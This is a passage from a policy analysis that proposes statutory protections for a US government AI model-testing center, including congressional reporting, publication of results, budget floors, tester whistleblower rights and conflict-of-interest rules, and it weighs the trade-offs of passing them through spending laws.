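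- A report to Congress at least once a year, which the director would send directly to the committees without anyone else's approval. Congress could require an unclassified report with a classified annex, as it did for DOE's counterintelligence office.
- A duty to publish the main results for every model within 30 days of its release, whether the developer is American or foreign. The director could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to tell Congress what they were and why.
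- A separate budget line with a minimum amount for testing, which the secretary could not transfer to other work. Congress would see both the director's original request and the figure that the White House approved.
- A ban on dual-hatting that covers informal arrangements as well as official posts. NIST's director could not also run the center, and its staff could not report to White House officials whose names appear nowhere in law.
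- A right for any tester to send technical findings to the department's inspector general and to Congress. The NNSA's laboratories have a similar right, and testers would need protection from dismissal for using it.
- Written reasons from a secretary who declines to suspend a model after a warning, within days and with a copy to Congress. The FRONTIER Act would need only a short amendment to require this.
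- A rule that a secretary who has negotiated a partnership with a company cannot decide whether to suspend its models. The decision could go to another Senate-confirmed official.
- Money for the testers' own experiments, so that they do not depend on developers or on a laboratory that works with them.
- An outside panel of scientists, some with security clearances, who could examine the secret results and publish their opinion of the methods. The AEC's safeguards panel played a similar part in the Fermi reactor case.

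Some of these rules conflict. A strict duty to publish could make companies less willing to volunteer their models, so Congress might also have to make testing compulsory. If a secretary with a conflict of interest must step aside, the official who takes over may know much less about AI. A minimum budget can also become a maximum, as often happens when money is short.

A fixed term and a new suspension power would need a permanent law, which Trump could veto. Congress could put the rules on budgets and reports into the annual spending laws, which a president cannot veto without also stopping money he wants. Lofgren plans to make legislation "more prescriptive on how money is spent," according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), though she was talking about science programs in general. Conditions in spending laws usually last only a year.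 A dispute over them could also delay the whole budget and send the testers home without pay, as happened to most of the NNSA's federal staff in October 2025.
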